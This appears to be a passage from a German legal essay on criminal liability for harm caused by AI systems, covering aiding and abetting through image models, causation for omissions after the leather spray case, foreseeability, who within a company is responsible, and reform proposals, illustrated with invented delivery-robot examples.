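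They concluded that the user is the main offender and that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. This person could be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative. According to Härtlein, however, merely producing realistic images that do not show real abuse is not punishable under §184b(1) no. 3. But §184b(3) covers obtaining and possessing realistic images, so a user who keeps the result will usually commit an offence that someone else can aid.

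Aiding requires intent, not just negligence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that missing or outdated safeguards can suggest that the person responsible accepted the risk of abuse. If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level, aiding is unlikely. Stating that a model is meant to generate nudity can help to prove intent, and building one to create abuse images makes the intent clear. When someone else modifies a model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever changed it last, although the original developer may still be liable. Hosting the model abroad is not a reliable defence, because §6 allows Germany to prosecute certain offences involving child abuse images wherever they occur.

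According to the finding on terms of use, forbidding users to generate abuse images does not protect the person responsible, and may even be evidence that they foresaw and accepted the risk. But a person can foresee a risk without accepting it. A ban that nobody enforces may well be a sign of indifference, while a ban backed by effective filters suggests that the person did not accept the risk.

Intent is also harder to prove for a more general reason. The BGH does not normally find aiding when someone provides an ordinary service and merely thinks a customer might misuse it. The risk must be so high that the helper is knowingly supporting someone evidently inclined to commit a crime. Most users of a general image model have lawful aims, so general awareness of abuse should rarely be enough. Knowledge that particular accounts keep requesting such images is much stronger evidence.

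The study is an expert assessment, and its team knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI. They cite a precedent from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach child abuse images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

### Hosted and downloadable models

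Aiding and abetting by a positive act, such as releasing a model, does not require a guarantor position. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally helped someone commit an intentional offence, and the court must then reduce the sentence (§27). If the defendant merely failed to stop the user, prosecutors must also show that the defendant was a guarantor, whether they charge aiding by omission or the offence itself.

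For a downloadable model, the main charge will concern its release. Once users have copied the file, the developer can usually do nothing about those copies, because it can neither see how they are used nor switch them off. The developer may still be able to replace or remove the version online. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues judge the safeguards by the standard that applies at the time of each download, not at the time of publication. A researcher who leaves an old model in a public archive may therefore face a new question of liability each time someone downloads it.

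A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and its safeguards must be up to date at every request. One can describe the provider's conduct as an act, generating another image, or as an omission, failing to block the request. Nussbaum considers a similar question for social networks, where some scholars treat automated operation as the provider's own act, performed by technical means. If courts accept this view for AI, they will not need to establish a guarantor position for new images. They will still need to do so when the provider merely leaves existing images on its servers. In that case, the DSA protects the provider until it learns of the images and fails to remove them promptly.

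The team nevertheless recommends hosting, because it allows providers to monitor use, improve filters and, if necessary, shut the model down. Hosting reduces legal risk only for providers that use this control. A provider that sees abuse and does nothing may face a greater legal risk than a developer who released a carefully filtered model and can no longer control it.

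## Proving that the omission caused the harm and that a particular person is to blame

To convict a guarantor of killing or injuring someone, a court must find that the guarantor ignored a duty, that the product caused the harm, and that the missing act would have prevented it. The court must also identify a particular person who could have foreseen the harm and had the power to do something about it.

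### Whether the product caused the injury

In the leather spray case, nobody could say which substance had damaged the users' lungs. The defendants doubted that the regional court had established any cause. The BGH held that a court can find that a product made people ill without knowing how, as long as it can rule out the other possible causes. The regional court had done so with the help of experts. The victims had fallen ill and recovered in very similar ways, and animals exposed to the same formulas had suffered similar lung damage. The finding stood even though only a tiny share of the cans had hurt anyone and the products had been on sale for years without such complaints.

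Critics such as Winfried Hassemer object that a court can rule out all other causes only if it knows what they are, which is doubtful when the mechanism is unknown. Armin Kaufmann had similarly argued about Contergan that a court cannot find that a drug harmed a particular child until scientists agree that it can cause such harm, because a judge's personal certainty cannot replace a missing law of nature. The courts have not accepted this. In a case about wood preservatives, the BGH (1995) held that judges may find causation even if scientists disagree and other causes remain possible. It still set the convictions aside, because the regional court had wrongly kept an expert whom the defence had challenged as biased.

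The objection is strongest where the symptoms are diffuse and have many possible causes, as they would be in a claim that months of conversation with a chatbot made someone ill. The objection is weak in the warehouse robot case, because everyone can see that the arm broke the wrist. The 1990 judgment does not require an explanation of why the model moved the arm, which may be impossible to give.

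### Whether the missing act would have prevented it

To decide whether the omission caused the harm, the BGH asked in turn whether the company would have ordered a recall, whether the recall would have reached the dealer in time, and whether the dealer would have obeyed it and kept the can from the customer. The court explained that the required probability bordering on certainty describes how convinced the judge must be, and does not permit a looser causal link than for positive acts.

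Many scholars, including Roxin and Schünemann, would convict if the omitted act would have considerably reduced the risk. They can argue that a rescue often depends on how other people would have behaved, which nobody can know for certain, so a careless guarantor benefits from the doubt. But a defendant normally should benefit from doubt, and if a reduced risk is enough, a court may punish someone for a death that would have happened anyway. The BGH noted in 1990 that the courts had not adopted the risk-reduction test.

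An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the standard. A firm has sold 10,000 delivery robots to shops. Three people report that a robot drove into them and injured their legs. The firm postpones a fix until after the Christmas rush, and another robot injures a fourth person. If the firm had issued a recall, 60% of owners would have followed it, leaving 4,000 robots on the pavements. A remote update would have reached 99.9% of the robots, all but ten.

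| Omitted measure (invented figures) | Chance of preventing the fourth injury | Bordering on certainty | Considerably reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | No | Yes |
| Remote update that always cures the fault | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Remote update that cures it in 70% of such situations | 69.9% | No | Yes |
| Remote shutdown | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

German courts do not set a percentage, but 60% is clearly too low. The figures are only a starting point, because the judge has to decide about one particular robot. If its owner had obeyed every earlier recall within a day, the prosecution may succeed despite the 60% figure. The case based on the update fails, even with the 99.9% figure, if the connection log shows that the robot was offline all week.

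Remote control makes the omission easier to prove because the maker only has to send the command, and no dealer or owner has to cooperate. It remains uncertain whether the new software would have worked, and an opaque model can help the defence on this point. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, points out that it is hard to establish how a machine-learning system would have behaved if its makers had programmed it with due care. He thinks hopes of settling this by computer simulation may be too optimistic, though he expects research on machine behaviour to help.

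Simulation should work best if the firm has kept the old model and the robot's sensor data from the accident, since experts can then run the corrected model on the same data. It is less reliable if the robot went on learning from its surroundings, because experts must guess what else it would have learned.

Prosecutors can often avoid this problem by basing the charge on a simpler measure, such as a shutdown or a fixed speed limit, which works in much the same way whatever the model would have decided. But the firm must have had a duty to take that measure. If three people have suffered bruised shins, the firm may only have to lower the speed, but three broken legs could justify taking the whole fleet off the pavement until the fix is ready.

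If the proof fails, a manager who accepted that someone else would be hurt may still be guilty of an attempt, but one who was merely careless is not criminally liable, because German law has no offence of negligent attempt.

### What the company had to foresee

Negligence also requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, which is awkward to apply to systems whose exact errors nobody can predict. Beck writes in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* that the more autonomous and dangerous a system is, the more certain it is to hurt someone eventually, and the harder it is to predict how. If that general knowledge were enough for negligence, almost anyone who built or used such a system would risk prosecution. She would therefore consider how probable, serious and specific the expected harm was.

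German courts generally require the result and the main features of the events to be foreseeable, but not the details. It is therefore enough to foresee a reasonably specific type of failure. After three reports that delivery robots do not notice people's legs, a fourth collision is foreseeable even if it happens in different light or on a different street. If the fourth person is instead burned by an exploding battery, the earlier reports do not show that this was foreseeable. Fateh-Moghadam compares learning systems to animals. The courts treat animals as sources of danger precisely because they are unpredictable, and a dog's owner does not have to foresee whom the dog will bite.

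Foreseeable harm is not a crime if it falls within permissible risk. According to Beck, the limit depends on how useful the system is and to whom, how well people can control it, and whether they have done everything possible to reduce the danger. She would allow more risk to users who have chosen it than to bystanders. The pedestrians in the example did not choose to share the pavement with robots, so the firm has to meet a stricter standard.

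Technical standards can help to set the limit, but Beck warns that some of them mainly reflect the industry's interests. Münster's *Bestrafte Innovation?* (2022) treats breaches of such rules only as evidence of negligence, and Kızılırmak likewise regards compliance as an indicator of due care. This leaves judges free to respond when a rule has fallen behind what engineers know.

Hilgendorf applies permissible risk to an accident near Aschaffenburg in 2012. A driver had a stroke and lost consciousness. His car would probably have run off the road, but its lane-keeping system steered it on into the town of Alzenau, where it killed a young woman and her child. The system clearly contributed to their deaths, and it was foreseeable that a driver might pass out with the system on. Hilgendorf nevertheless thinks the manufacturer was not negligent, because such systems prevent more injuries than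 they cause and society accepts the remaining danger if the manufacturer keeps it as low as it reasonably can.

This argument is convincing for the sale of the car but weaker for the years afterwards, because carmakers learned from the accident what could go wrong. A manufacturer that could have programmed its cars to recognise an unresponsive driver and stop, but did not, can no longer rely on the general usefulness of lane-keeping. For the same reason, Münster's conclusions do not automatically apply to omissions. He studies negligent killing and injury through the release of autonomous products, when a company has test results but no injury reports. Kızılırmak considers whether permissible risk could leave nobody liable for harm done by a useful system, but also sees control as central to liability. A company that can still change its robots remotely keeps much control over them.

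### Finding the responsible person

In the leather spray case, the BGH rejected the defence that a director's own vote would have changed nothing. The company's directors decided by majority, and one of them was so dominant that a decision against him seemed practically impossible. The BGH held that a director who fails to do his part to bring about a necessary recall helps to cause the failure to recall, even if the others would have outvoted him. If the directors unanimously decide against the recall, they are liable as co-perpetrators (Mittäter), which means that each answers for the joint decision.

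Without this rule, every director could escape liability by pointing to the same failure by the others. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement of near certainty, because changing one vote would not have produced a recall. Joint liability solves the problem for intentional offences, since the court can ask what would have happened if all the directors had done their duty. German law has traditionally recognised co-perpetrators only where people act intentionally, so the result is harder to explain for the injuries that the directors caused negligently. Scholars still disagree about whether people can be jointly negligent.

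The BGH also limited each director's duty to using all his rights to obtain a board decision on the recall. Company law did not allow any of them to order it alone, although the regional court had thought it did. A director who argues for a recall and loses the vote has therefore done much more to meet this duty than one who stays silent.

The company had divided its business into chemistry, technology and purchasing, administration, and sales. Normally a director is criminally responsible only for his own area. But when reports of injuries from a mass-produced article accumulate, the crisis affects the whole company and the entire board must deal with it. The heads of the two sales subsidiaries each remained responsible for their own brand, even though they ranked below the parent company's sales director. The finance director of an AI company, as a board member, could not leave the response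 to a series of injuries to the engineers.

Below the board, duties depend on who has taken over which task. *Garantenstellung und Garantenpflicht des Werkstattleiters eines Transportunternehmens* (Lindemann 2008) discusses a BGH decision about a vehicle workshop employee and the dangers from defects in a vehicle under his control. In the robot company, the comparable person is the head of product safety. By delegating the monitoring to her, the directors make her a guarantor, but they still have to choose someone competent, give her enough staff and check that she does the work. If she has no authority to stop the fleet, she must make sure that the people with that authority learn of the danger, and they are then responsible for deciding whether to stop it.

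People who share work may generally rely on each other to do it properly until they have reason to doubt it. The robot company can trust a reputable supplier's camera, but not after its own logs show that the camera fails in low sun. The leather spray directors' chief chemist had assured them that nothing called for a recall, but they could not rely on this because they knew of the injuries themselves. Fateh-Moghadam would not extend this principle to learning machines, because it presupposes that the party relied on is a responsible person, so an operator has to keep checking the system.

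The hardest cases involve models built by hundreds of people. One team collects the data, another trains the model, a third tests it and a customer adapts it. The fault may lie in the combination, with no single mistake behind it. Beck expects that prosecutors will often be unable to prove an error by any one person. She also warns that prosecutors tend to single out individuals because the evidence against them is easier to find or the public is watching.

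Omissions are easier to trace to a person because prosecutors do not have to discover who introduced the fault. They need to know who read the reports and who could have ordered the update, and emails and access records will often show both. Companies often have a "human in the loop" who formally approves what the machine proposes. She is the obvious suspect but may be the wrong one. Beck argues that the result is hardly her work if she has only seconds to decide, cannot see how the machine reached its proposal, or would find it very hard to overrule. In that case, investigators should turn to the managers who designed her job.

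### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Many authors fear that these difficulties create a responsibility gap, in which an AI system does serious harm and nobody is held responsible. In a 2025 book, Lasse Ferdinand Quarck argues that people lose confidence in the law if harmful conduct has no consequences, and that the state cannot accept such a gap. Spilgies (2026) reviews the book in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* and finds the argument circular, because it assumes that a machine's behaviour can call the law into question. He says one could use the same reasoning to demand punishment for small children. He also criticises Quarck for ignoring the scholars who doubt that the gap exists.

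Fateh-Moghadam draws on an older distinction between misfortune (Unglück) and wrong (Unrecht). People do not look for a culprit when a storm or disease harms them, and he would likewise not punish anyone for harm from a machine whose makers took due care. He adds that doctors are often acquitted because nobody can prove that proper treatment would have saved the patient, and that lawyers do not regard this as an intolerable gap in liability.

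This is a good answer when a careful company was surprised by the first injury. It is less satisfying when a company ignored three reports and escapes liability only because its model is too opaque for anyone to test whether the missing fix would have prevented the injury. The injury is then more than bad luck, even if the court cannot attribute it to the omission. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because a manufacturer designs its product and so decides how well it can later reconstruct what the product did, while a doctor has no such control over a patient.

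### Proposals for reform

Hilgendorf proposes a new offence of placing dangerous AI products on the market without sufficient safeguards. The offender would be punishable only if someone was hurt, but the injury would be an "objective condition of punishability". Prosecutors would still have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but no longer that better ones would have prevented the injury. The criminal code already uses such a condition for brawls (§231), where a participant can be guilty if someone dies, regardless of who struck the fatal blow.

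Fateh-Moghadam objects that this removes an essential limit on liability for negligence. He also opposes a general ban on releasing risky systems, because it would reflect only the dangers of innovation and not its benefits. He could accept narrower offences, such as selling care robots without a special licence. Münster discusses the example of the Medicines Act, under which marketing unsafe drugs is already a crime. Ibold and Kızılırmak also discuss endangerment offences for AI products.

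An offence limited to placing products on the market would not cover the delivery robot case, because the robots were already in use when the reports came in. The legislature would also have to criminalise the failure to respond to known dangers. Such an offence would fit the problem better than Hilgendorf's, and it would be fairer to manufacturers, who would be punishable only for what they did after being warned.

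Others would rather punish the company. The authorities can already fine it for an offence by one of its leading people, and they don't always have to establish which one. Under §130 of the Regulatory Offences Act, they can also fine business owners and managers who neglect their duty to supervise, if proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much more difficult. Here the law already accepts proof of something close to a reduced risk. A government bill of 2020 would have introduced tougher sanctions for companies, with fines of up to 10% of turnover for the largest, but parliament never passed it. The traditional objection to punishing companies is that a company cannot be guilty, and that the fine also hurts shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. According to Spilgies, Quarck rejects corporate guilt, although he reports that corporate criminal liability in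 Austria has not harmed the rest of its criminal law.

Quarck would instead punish the AI itself, once it is advanced enough to count as an "e-person". Most German scholars oppose this, both under current law and as a reform. Fateh-Moghadam argues that a machine can avoid collisions without understanding that killing is wrong, so punishing it would not reaffirm the rule against killing. This is less obvious now than when he wrote it in 2019, because language models can explain such rules and give reasons for following them. His stronger objection is that if the machine were the offender, the people behind it could claim they had been entitled to rely on it. The managers who postponed the fix, for example, could blame the machine.
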